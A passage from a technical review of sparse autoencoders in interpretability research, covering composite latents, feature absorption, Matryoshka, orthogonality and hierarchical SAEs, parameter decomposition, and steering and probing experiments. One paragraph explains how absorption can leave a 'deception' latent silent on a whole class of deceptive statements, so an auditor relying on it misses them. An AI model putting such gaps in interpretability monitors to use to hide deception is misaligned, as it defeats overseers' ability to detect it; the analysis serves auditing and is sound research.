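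*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that agreement between training runs is easier to measure than recovery of the true concepts, because it can be checked without access to those concepts. Agreement falls as SAEs get wider, so by this standard the directions in narrow SAEs look more basic. But if a mixture is the best use of a small dictionary, every run should find the same mixture. Agreement can therefore help identify arbitrary directions, but when two sets of directions both recur across runs, it can't show which is made from the other.

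### What later layers respond to

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that methods using only activations are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may differ from the features the model uses in its computations. This is a problem for any criterion based on activations alone. A commenter objected that activations can show when a space divides into independent parts, without looking at later layers. According to the reply, this is true, but the model might still use combinations of those parts as its units. The reply adds that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may".

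Only a model's non-linear steps can show which decomposition is more basic. A linear layer's response to the "Einstein" direction equals the sum of its responses to any two vectors that add up to that direction, even arbitrary ones. At a non-linear step, the difference can show up. Suppose blue and square each have strength 1 when present, and a neuron adds their strengths, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero. It gives 0.5 for a blue square and 0 for blue or square alone, so it responds to the pair as a unit. A neuron that instead subtracts 0.5 from the strength of blue responds to blue whatever the shape.

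Researchers could add each part separately to a neutral input, then add both together, and compare the effects. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, some later step probably uses the combination as a unit. If the effects add up, the parts may have separate uses, or the later steps may be close to linear in that range.

Which decomposition is more basic can depend on the behaviour. Chanin and colleagues found that the model uses the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent separately when it spells, but the model might still use the whole latent when it predicts which word follows "short".

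### Units in the weights

Parameter decomposition is a way of looking for units in a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that splits the weights into components that are each as simple as possible. The components are also faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights, and minimal, meaning as few as possible are needed on each input.

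*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extends the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which measures how far the incoming activation vector points along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the matrix's output. A second network predicts which subcomponents matter on each input. The others must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's output much. Training includes a search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

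This requirement penalises spurious combinations. Suppose a weight matrix passes on the strengths of blue and square, so two subcomponents describe it fully. A rival decomposition adds a third subcomponent for "blue square" and counts only that one as important when both attributes are present. Its output is correct when the other two are off. But the output must also be correct when they are on, and then they reproduce the blue square a second time, which doubles the output. If the model instead had a neuron that responded only to blue squares, the subcomponent that feeds it could point along the combined direction, and the combination would then be a single unit.

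Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times their usual number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, with similar accuracy and sparsity. They also trained transcoders, which are dictionaries like SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If the model has a definite set of units, one would expect the number in use to stop growing at some point, but this has not been observed with SAEs.

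However, the decomposition only partly passes its own test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of subcomponents to remove, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a search that is too strict can exploit random interference and rule out good decompositions, but they don't know how strict it should be.

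They also say that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that there is no general way to measure how short the latter is. Their results also don't yet bear directly on "Einstein". That would require checking whether subcomponents in a model with an "Einstein" latent respond to that latent's whole direction or to the directions for "German" and "science".

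### The strong feature hypothesis

Each of these criteria assumes that a model has units to find. A stronger version of this assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, is that a model's whole computation consists of operations on single directions, each representing a concept people can understand. Many experiments support the weaker claim that models represent some properties as directions, but this doesn't imply the strong feature hypothesis.

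One reason for doubt is that concepts have no obvious smallest size. "Dog" could be a simple concept with breeds as variations, or a summary of the breeds. Another is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a search 200 moves deep found that the move had the best expected result, yet contain no variable that represents this reason. Some variables, such as a counter for how many times a step has run, may also have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them.

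Finding a direction can also leave most of the explanation undone. An "Arabic" latent might depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar, and we can't tell which from its decoder direction.

One reply is to drop the requirement that people can understand the concepts. The hypothesis then concerns only the format of the computation, and a latent that nobody can interpret no longer counts against it. To refute it, researchers would need to find a mechanism that affects the model's behaviour but can't be described as operations on single directions. Peng and colleagues argue that one-dimensional features with correlated strengths can produce shapes like the circle of weekdays, which had seemed to be such a mechanism. They recovered curves for dates and colour codes from small sets of latents.

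SAEs can be useful even if the hypothesis is false, but defending them on this ground gives up the claim that one decomposition must be more basic. Latents that recur across SAEs of different widths are evidence for some preferred directions, though not for a complete set of them. For directions outside the preferred ones, there may be no fact about which of two decompositions is more basic, only about which better explains a given behaviour.

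### Parts or inferences

A model could have definite units that are not related as parts and wholes. On the containment model of concepts, "German" is a part of "Einstein", so "Einstein" can't also be a part of "German". On the inferential model, either concept can lead to the other.

Together, the two decompositions seem to fit the inferential model better than containment, because one finds broad concepts in narrow latents and the other finds narrow concepts in broad latents. But a small SAE's "German" latent could include some of "Einstein" only because the dictionary is too small to have a separate latent for him. This circularity would count against containment only if it held between features that the language model itself uses.

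The order in which components appear could provide better evidence. If "German" is a component of "Einstein", it should be present as soon as the model represents Einstein, and in every context. If the model instead infers "German" from "Einstein", the "German" direction might appear some layers later, and disabling the weights that add it should leave the rest of the representation intact. The meta-SAE for "Einstein" used decoder directions from a single layer, so it can't distinguish these cases.

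### Experiments on a single model

The two decompositions may conflict less than they appear to. On the molecular model, a wide SAE with too few active latents learns mixtures of parent and child features. A meta-SAE could correctly separate these mixtures, and its meta-latents would approximate the parent features that an SAE with more active latents represents separately. Bussmann and colleagues could then be right about their SAE's latents while Peng and colleagues are right about the underlying model's features.

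Running both methods on one model would show how much disagreement is left. The table lists the results that would favour each side.

| Experiment | Directions from small SAEs are more basic | Directions from large SAEs are more basic |
|---|---|---|
| Train wide SAEs with more and more active latents, and a meta-SAE on each | Explained variance stays near 55% | Explained variance falls towards the 10% or so expected for unrelated directions |
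| Remove the broad directions from "Einstein" and test what remains | The remainder has no effect on predictions | The remainder affects predictions about Einstein and recurs across training runs |
| Compare latents with the input directions of weight subcomponents | Subcomponents match the broad directions | Subcomponents match the narrow directions |

The first experiment could mislead if a model's true features have similar directions. The second could give a mixed result, in which the remainder affects predictions about Einstein while "German" and "science" also have their own effects.

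## Training methods that aim for less composite latents

Nothing in the usual SAE loss favours a basic direction over a useful combination. Researchers have tried to change this by adding terms to the loss or constraints on the dictionary. Each method lowers some measure of overlap between latents but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. A latent that scores well on these measures can still be a combination.

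### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is several SAEs in one. Its latents have a fixed order. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the input alone, and so must the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents and the decoder offset. Another term, also common in ordinary SAEs, revives latents that have stopped activating. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it.

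This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent, with direction p, and only a larger dictionary contains the "short" latent. The token "short" has the activation vector p + c. If the "short" latent absorbs p and the "starts with S" latent is inactive, the full reconstruction is still exact, but the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the "starts with S" latent is active, that error is 1. The same penalty discourages latents for combinations. If "blue" and "square" are in the smallest dictionary, replacing them with a "blue square" latent from a larger dictionary raises the smallest dictionary's error from 0 to 2. If they stay active, the "blue square" latent duplicates what they already represent.

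The protection is weaker within a group. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents in its main experiment. The last step adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the total, and only the final error term includes them. The ordinary sparsity pressure could still merge two features that first get latents in this group.

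Nesting also reintroduces hedging in the narrow inner dictionaries. Suppose a child feature occurs on a fifth of its parent's inputs, and the inner dictionary has a latent only for the parent. This latent always adds p + εc, where p and c are the parent and child directions. The inner dictionary's error is lowest at ε = 0.2. The full dictionary also has a child latent, so its error is lowest at ε = 0. The sum of the two errors is lowest at ε = 0.11, so the parent latent keeps about half of the mixing that minimizes the inner error alone.

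On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It represented each first letter with one latent, while the BatchTopK SAE spread this information over three. Meta-SAEs also explained less of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

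In a smaller experiment on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words without such gaps, alongside specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

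The error terms for the smaller dictionaries are evidently what reduces absorption. Giving them less weight improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations to the level of a BatchTopK SAE, but made absorption worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but hurt both predictions and interpretability scores. No nesting is therefore obviously correct, and the choice of sizes partly determines which concepts count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

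### Pushing decoder directions apart

A composite latent's direction is similar to the directions of its parts, which suggests penalising similarity itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add this term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

γ × average over latents i of (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

For each latent, training finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction and squares the cosine similarity between the two. The average of these squares is added to the loss as a penalty, whose weight γ was 0.25. Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would take about two billion comparisons per step, so each step randomly divides the latents into eight groups and searches only within each group. Any two latents are therefore compared in about one step out of eight.

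For the coloured shapes, this penalty favours the right dictionary. Each of the nine pair latents shares a colour or a shape with others, so its highest similarity to another latent is 0.5 and its penalty is 0.25. The six attribute latents are perpendicular to each other, so they have no penalty.

The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active latents on average. Nearest similarity is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest neighbour. The next column shows the share of the decoder directions' variance that a meta-SAE explains.

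| SAE | Activation variance explained | Nearest similarity | Explained by meta-SAE | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 49.0% | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 34.9% | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 34.0% | 0.095 |

OrtSAE loses less reconstruction accuracy than the Matryoshka SAE and has the lowest overlap, but its absorption rate is about six times the Matryoshka SAE's. The ordering is the same on Llama 3 8B. Low similarity between directions therefore doesn't ensure low absorption. One reason may be that absorbed components can be small. For example, a component like "starts with S" in the "short" latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, would add only about 0.014 to the squared penalty, so training would reduce the penalty very little by removing it.

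The penalty adds little training time when it is computed on every fifth step. This version took 4% to 11% longer to train than a BatchTopK SAE, depending on the number of groups. The Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer in the same comparison, much less than the 50% that its developers reported.

Korznikov and colleagues also count the OrtSAE latents that have no counterpart in a BatchTopK SAE, where a counterpart is a latent with a similarity of at least 0.2. They find that 9% of OrtSAE latents have no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents have none in the OrtSAE. They interpret the difference as the discovery of new features. But a random direction would also have no counterpart, since its closest match among 65,536 others in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. A comparison across random seeds would help separate new features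 from noise.

The OrtSAE paper gives examples of BatchTopK latents rebuilt from OrtSAE latents with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A latent for the word "Queen" became a narrower "Queen" latent plus one for titles and royalty. A latent for "jaw" became one for "jaw", one for the mouth and one for the token "aw". In both cases a latent for the specific word remained after the general concepts had separated, as one would expect if the original latent had absorbed the more general concepts. In the meta-SAE's decomposition of "Einstein", by contrast, every listed part is a more general property. The examples include only close fits, so they don't show how many latents divide this neatly.

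*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty, the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of decoder directions. This sum penalizes many weak overlaps as well as each latent's overlap with its closest neighbour.

### Training against a meta-SAE

A combination of many parts can escape a penalty on pairs. If a latent combines ten perpendicular directions equally, its similarity to each is only 0.32, and OrtSAE's penalty on it is 0.1. Yet eight of those directions together account for 80% of its squared length. Levinson therefore trains a meta-SAE alongside the primary SAE and penalises latents that the meta-SAE reconstructs well. The penalty for latent i is

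pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it. The primary SAE's loss becomes its usual loss plus λ times the average of pᵢ over all latents. The constant σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. If σ² = 1 and directions have length one, a latent that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly has a penalty of 1. A latent with 55% of its squared length explained has a penalty of 0.64, and one with nothing explained has a penalty of 0.37.

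Training alternates between updating the primary SAE for ten steps and the meta-SAE for five. The primary SAE's updates, made with the meta-SAE fixed, move each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. The meta-SAE then trains on the new directions to find the shared structure that remains, and the primary SAE moves away from that structure in the next round.

The main experiment trained an SAE with 20,480 latents, 64 of them active on average, on residual stream activations from layer 20 of GPT-2 large over 100 million tokens. The baseline, which Levinson calls the solo SAE, had the same settings but no meta-SAE. The main measure was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two latents' on-off patterns, which is 0 if the two are active together as often as chance predicts. Levinson averaged its absolute value over about 209 million pairs of latents, using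 35 million new tokens.

The table gives the change in this average for nine settings, with the change in squared reconstruction error in brackets.

| λ | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% (+2.0%) | −3.8% (+3.5%) | −3.5% (+1.8%) |
| 0.3 | −1.5% (+5.5%) | −7.5% (+9.3%) | −4.4% (+5.7%) |
| 1.0 | +3.8% (+13.1%) | +2.8% (+19.6%) | +2.6% (+13.5%) |

The best setting lowered co-occurrence by 7.5% and raised squared error by 9.3%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the solo SAE. The strongest penalty made co-occurrence worse at every value of σ², which contradicts Levinson's statement that the effect grows steadily with λ. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data. A latent pushed off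 its proper direction leaves an error that other latents must correct, so they would tend to be active together.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The solo SAE's average was 0.00227, so a 7.5% reduction gives 0.00210. But four other solo SAEs, trained to measure the variation between runs, averaged about 0.00215 and differed by only about 0.00001. The improvement over those four is about 2%. Unless the conditions differed, either the solo SAE in the main comparison was unusually bad or something other than the penalty accounts for much of the gap. Levinson also chose the best of nine settings partly by this measure, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on a new test.

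Levinson also tested whether joint training made latents easier to interpret. A language model described each latent, and a judge used the description to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means always right, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 with joint training, or from about 61.5% to 62.4% correct choices. With 20,456 pairs of latents matched across the two SAEs, even this small average gain is statistically clear, but the jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs.

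The word "too" is the clearest example of a change in what latents represent. In the solo SAE, one latent responded to the word in two senses, excess ("it was too hot") and addition ("me too"). The jointly trained SAE had a separate latent for each sense. The excess latent had an interpretability score of 0.681 and the addition latent 0.174, both lower than the original latent's 0.727.

The separation isn't complete, because the two new latents must be active together on some tokens. The original latent's activity had a phi coefficient of 0.71 with the excess latent and 0.80 with the addition latent. The squares of these coefficients add up to 1.14, but they could add up to no more than about 1 if the new latents were never active together. The phi coefficient between the new latents must be at least 0.14.

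Dividing the "too" latent by sense is different from breaking up a composite. Breaking up a "red triangle" latent would produce two broader latents, one for red and one for triangle, that are both active on red triangles, whereas the "too" latent was replaced by two narrower ones. The original latent was closer to polysemantic than to composite, and its replacement looks much like ordinary feature splitting. Levinson argues that if latents really become more atomic, one solo latent should overlap with several distinct joint latents, but feature splitting would also produce that pattern.

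Levinson calls the results on Gemma 2 9B only directional. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and had not finished training, and the co-occurrence scan covered just 5 million tokens and gave mixed results. The setting that was best on GPT-2 large raised the interpretability score by 8.6% on about 1,000 latents, but none of the other five settings showed a clear gain, so chance may have contributed. The same setting also split a latent for "cookies" into food and web tracking. The phi coefficients again imply overlap, of at least 0.32 between the food latent and one of the web latents.

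### What low overlap and low co-occurrence measure

Co-occurrence can be lower in the more composite dictionary. Among the coloured shapes, "blue" and "square" are independent, so their phi coefficient is 0. Two colours never occur together, so each pair of colours has a coefficient of −0.5 if the three colours are equally common, and the same holds for shapes. The average absolute value over all 15 pairs of attribute latents is 0.2. With nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, only one is active at a time, and every pair of latents has a coefficient of −0.125. The combined latents score better on this measure because merging two properties into one latent removes the need for two latents to be active together.

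Penalizing similarity between directions avoids that mistake but can fail to distinguish composites from more basic directions. In the toy model with two hidden dimensions, the four diagonals were just as perpendicular to each other as the four axes, so any similarity penalty would be the same for both sets. A composite latent can also lower its penalty without splitting into its parts. If a "blue square" latent tilts until a third of its squared length lies along an unrelated direction, the meta-SAE can no longer reconstruct that third, and Levinson's penalty falls from 1 to 0.72 at σ² = 1. This tilt would worsen the main SAE's reconstruction. Joint training also increased reconstruction error, but that increase doesn't show that latents tilted in this way.

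Real features may have similar directions, as the base64 latents for letters and digits might. If they do, a penalty that pushes them apart makes the dictionary a less accurate description of the model. The same is true of latents that cover neighbouring parts of a circle. Subspace SAEs group such latents instead of pushing them apart.

Tests that don't use overlap give mixed results. RAVEL is a benchmark that changes one property of an entity, such as the country of a city, and checks whether its other properties stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE latents scored equally on it, despite the large differences in overlap. Matryoshka SAEs did best at removing misleading associations from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier for professions, and OrtSAE came second. Models trained only on chess or Othello come closest to a test with known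 features, because the state of the board is known. In that setting, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant advantage for nesting, and slightly worse results when many latents were active. The model had only 512 dimensions, so the result may not carry over to large language models, but it doesn't support the claim that less overlap means truer features.

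### Dictionaries with parents and children

If related concepts really do share a direction, an SAE could record the relation instead of removing it. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, take feature splitting as evidence that the model's concepts form a hierarchy. Their hierarchical SAE trains four SAEs at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each reconstructs the activations alone with about 50 active latents. Most latents in the three larger SAEs have a parent in the next smaller one, and the loss includes a term for every parent that has children:

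ρ‖contribution of the parent − sum of its children's contributions‖²

A latent's contribution is its decoder direction times its activation. The value of ρ is 0.01. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's, at a rate of 5%, so that the two become interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each child to the parent with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

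This method organises composite latents more than it breaks them up. In the base64 example, the parent contributes b + 0.25l + 0.25d on a letter. A child that contributes b + 0.5l differs from the parent by a squared distance of 0.125, while a child that contributes only the letter-specific part, 0.5l, differs by 1.125. The extra term therefore rewards children that contain their parent's direction, which are composite in the geometric sense. The benefit is that the smaller SAE keeps a separate latent for the general concept, linked to the latents for its specific versions.

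In a hierarchical SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a latent for time divided into daily and longer timescales, and the daily one divided into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day. Luo and colleagues compared the hierarchical SAE with ordinary SAEs whose latents they linked after training. At 16,384 latents, the hierarchical SAE scored 0.922 on absorption and the ordinary one 0.844, where higher is better. It explained almost the same share of variance (71.0% against 71.2%) but did slightly worse on two tests of targeted editing. At 2,048 latents, the absorption scores were nearly equal. The links between latents were also more consistent in the hierarchical SAE, although a child can still be active when its parent is not.

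*Tree SAE* (2026) sets a child latent's activation to zero unless its parent is active. By Dorrell's analysis, the L1 loss would eliminate this pattern. The rule prevents full absorption between a parent and its assigned child, in which the child is active but the parent isn't. It doesn't by itself rule out partial absorption, in which the parent is active but too weakly. In a fixed tree, children whose parents are never active could never activate either, so training reassigns them.

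*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a different penalty for its top-level latents, which pushes each latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction. Related concepts can then have similar decoder directions as long as the encoder can distinguish them. But this penalty does not detect absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' derivation, the parent's encoder direction is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp, so their dot product is δ − δ = 0 whatever the amount of absorption. OrtSAE's penalty would detect the overlap because it compares the decoder directions, p and c + δp.

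### The dictionary or the encoder

All these methods are meant to improve the dictionary, but the problem could be the encoder, which may be too simple to activate the right latents even when the dictionary is good. For instance, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder used earlier left a squared error of 0.08 on the input (3, 1).

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces this encoder with matching pursuit, which picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. On (3, 1), it picks (1, 0) with an activation of 3, then (0, 1) with an activation of 1, which leaves no error. Each new latent explains something that the previous one didn't, so concepts at different levels of a hierarchy should be nearly perpendicular, while concepts at the same level may overlap. The method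 can still pick composites that are already in the dictionary. For example, on (1, 1) it picks (0.6, 0.8) first.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations on synthetic data with known features that outnumbered the dimensions. They held out certain combinations of features for testing. They then replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each input's activations to minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.

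With the true dictionary, FISTA's activations predicted a property of unseen combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 features. With dictionaries learned by SAEs, replacing the encoder did not meaningfully improve results. Many of the learned directions were substantially wrong, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor, although they say SAEs fail at both learning the dictionary and inferring activations.

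Absorption shows why a better encoder may not help after training. If the parent latent's direction is p and the child's is (p + c)/√2, the only exact way to write p + c is with the child latent alone. Even an ideal encoder would leave the parent inactive, because the error is in the child's direction. Encoder failure also can't directly explain the meta-SAE results, since a meta-SAE uses only decoder directions.

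The swap doesn't rule out that the encoder harms the dictionary during training, however. An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, so the directions adapt to whatever activations the encoder can produce. The same study trained dictionaries with FISTA in place of an encoder from the start. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, 10 of them active at once, the average correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 training examples. More data didn't bring SAEs to that level. Results from tied SAEs also suggest that the encoder affects what is learned, since restricting it during training was enough to prevent absorption in toy models. But FISTA's advantage shrank as the problem grew, and with 10,000 features the correlation was only about 0.3.

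The study measured how far learned directions were from the nearest true feature, not whether they were sums of two or three features. A direction can be wrong without being such a sum, so the study is better evidence that SAE dictionaries are faulty than that their latents are composite. The true features of Gemma 2 2B are unknown, so the researchers could compare only how well each method's activations classified text. FISTA-trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries averaged 95.8%, TopK SAEs 94.6%, and linear probes on the raw activations 95.6%. These tests used familiar combinations of concepts, whereas the SAEs trained on synthetic data failed on combinations withheld from training. No public benchmark yet withholds chosen combinations in natural text.

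## What composite latents mean for reading and changing a model

Most people who use an SAE take a dictionary that someone else trained, so they have to work with whatever composite latents it contains. A composite latent can still add the right vector to the reconstruction, so composition alone does not harm methods that use the sum of all active latents. It causes problems when someone treats a composite latent as if it represented a single property.

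### What an active or silent latent shows

A latent's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most. If a latent labelled "blue square" is active, blue and square are probably both present, because its encoder responds to the two together. But the label may omit a part. The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B also contains the direction for "starts with S". This isn't clear from its examples, because they are all forms of one word. An active composite latent also adds all its parts to the reconstruction, even if one is absent from the text. If the Einstein latent contains "German", the reconstruction of a sentence about a French baker named Einstein will contain some "German".

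A latent's inactivity is much weaker evidence than its activation. Suppose a "deception" latent is active on 95% of deceptive statements and on no honest ones. If an auditor thinks a statement has a 50% chance of being deceptive and then finds the latent inactive, they should lower that estimate to about 5%. This assumes the latent is equally likely to miss every kind of deceptive statement.

Absorption instead concentrates the misses in one kind of statement. Suppose the missed 5% are exactly the deceptive statements about money, because a narrower latent for financial deception includes the general deception direction and activates in place of the general latent. The general latent then doesn't activate on any statement about money, honest or not, so the auditor learns nothing from its inactivity and the estimate should stay at 50%. Checking a thousand more statements about money wouldn't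 help. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deception as cases where users need confidence that a latent tracks a behaviour fully.

One remedy is to look for the concept in the whole reconstruction. If u is the direction of a linear probe for the concept, then

u · x̂ = u · c + Σ fᵢ (u · dᵢ)

where c is the decoder offset, fᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. Each active latent counts in proportion to how much of the concept its direction contains, so the sum includes absorbing latents. Finding u takes labelled examples, though, and anyone who has them could apply the probe to the model's activations directly. What the SAE adds is a list of the latents that carry the concept.

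### Turning Tokyo into Paris

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, for example by holding a latent at a chosen value. Steering with a composite latent changes all its parts at once. Bussmann and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Small whether meta-latents allow finer control, using facts about cities and a simplified version of the RAVEL benchmark.

The researchers' SAE with 49,152 latents has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. The meta-SAE rebuilds the Tokyo latent's direction from four meta-latents: city references, names starting with T, references to Japan, and suffixes of the form "-i*o". It rebuilds the Paris latent's direction from city references, "-us" substrings, French cities and regions, features of Romance-language words, and capital cities. In the first edit, the researchers held the Tokyo latent at zero and the Paris latent at its usual activation for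 Paris. In the second, they changed the Tokyo latent's direction by setting some of its meta-latents to zero, adding some of Paris's, and rescaling the result.

The table gives log-probabilities for the competing answers to prompts such as "Tokyo is a city in the country of". The last column shows the results after removing the meta-latents for city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, and adding only the Romance-language meta-latent.

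| Attribute | Answer | Unedited | Whole latents swapped | Chosen meta-latents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | −11.15 | −19.30 | −12.29 |
| | France | −16.93 | −9.99 | −13.27 |
| Language | Japanese | −9.56 | −14.14 | −12.21 |
| | French | −16.40 | −9.86 | −10.87 |
| Continent | Asia | −12.41 | −14.61 | −13.14 |
| | Europe | −14.85 | −13.31 | −14.38 |
| Currency | Yen | −11.20 | −13.24 | −13.27 |
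| | Euro | −14.97 | −12.35 | −11.50 |

Swapping the whole latents changed all four attributes. Swapping only the chosen meta-latents changed the language and currency, but Japan and Asia remained the more likely country and continent. The country nearly changed too. If the reported values are natural logarithms, Japan was about 330 times as likely as France before the edit and only 2.7 times as likely after it.

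All of these answers are improbable. Even the most likely, "Japanese" in the unedited model, has a probability of about 0.007%, because GPT-2 Small is poor at producing such facts. The test therefore shows that the edit changed the ranking of unlikely answers. The researchers didn't measure side effects on other text. They considered Tokyo, Paris and Cairo but report detailed results only for turning Tokyo into Paris.

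The successful edit came from trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. Four of Tokyo's could each be kept or removed, and four of Paris's could each be added or left out, giving 256 combinations. None of them changed the country alone. Of the 16 possible patterns of change in the four attributes, counting no change, the search produced five: no change; currency alone; language and currency; language, currency and country; and all four.

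Each pattern contains the one before it, as it would if the edits moved the model along a single scale from Tokyo to Paris. But the meta-latent edits changed the currency first, and gradually replacing one whole latent with the other would probably give a different order. If the gaps in the table changed in proportion to the amount replaced, the country would change first, 38% of the way along, and the currency last, at 81%. Meta-latents therefore seem to offer some control that whole latents don't, though only an experiment with partial swaps could confirm it.

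The labels of the meta-latents explain the results poorly. Replacing the Romance-language meta-latent with "-us" moved Tokyo to France, although "Paris" at most sounds as if it ends that way. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this happened because few other major capitals have that ending, but they find the explanation unsatisfactory. Japan also stayed ahead in the main edit even though the researchers had removed "references to Japan". The edit kept only the "-i*o" suffix from the Tokyo meta-latents, so other latents or the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct probably kept Japan ahead. Rebuilding the direction from meta-latents also discards its residual, and that loss alone could have changed some answers.

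Whole latents can still be useful for steering when someone wants all the associated properties to change together. Composition also may not be what limits targeted edits, since SAEs with much less overlap between latents scored no better on RAVEL in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison.

People also steer with several latents at once, which works predictably only if their effects add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and measured the effect on behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. For agreement in Mistral 7B, a sum of one fixed effect per latent left about 2% of the variation unexplained. The unexplained share rose to 12% when they mixed the same contributions into 16 random combinations with the same total. The SAE's own latents did better than the random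 mixtures in all 18 pairings of model and behaviour.

This suggests that composites are usually safe to combine, but it doesn't show that the latents are atomic, because the effects of composites can add up too. Steering on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, was less predictable. The ranking of latent combinations predicted from single effects correlated with the measured ranking at only 0.59. Including the effects of pairs in the prediction raised the correlation to 0.78.

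### Probing and concept removal at different widths

In the world of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one latent per attribute can identify blue objects with a single latent, but a dictionary with one latent per colour-shape pair needs three. Its "blue square" latent alone misses blue circles and blue triangles, so it classifies only seven of the nine objects correctly. For the concept "blue square", the pair dictionary is better, because one of its latents is enough, while neither "blue" nor "square" is enough alone. The best dictionary for a probe is therefore the one whose latents are about as broad as the concept.

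Leask and colleagues trained single-latent probes on eight GPT-2 SAEs, from 768 to 98,304 latents wide. The eight datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews and identifying the language of a text. They report that width affected accuracy in a complex way that varied by dataset, so no width was best on all eight.

Reconstruction, by contrast, improved steadily with width, so an SAE can reconstruct activations better without having a better latent for a particular concept. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest SAE to 1.14 in the widest. The share of the model's prediction performance that the reconstruction preserved rose from 91.5% to 98.0%, on a scale where zeroing the activations counts as 0%. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, so differences in sparsity probably explain little of the mixed probing results.

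Leask and colleagues tested concept removal with one linear classifier per class, trained on the model's activations. For each class, they removed up to 50 latents that were more active on that class and whose decoder directions aligned with its classifier. A clean removal lowers the accuracy of that class's classifier and leaves the accuracy of the others unchanged.

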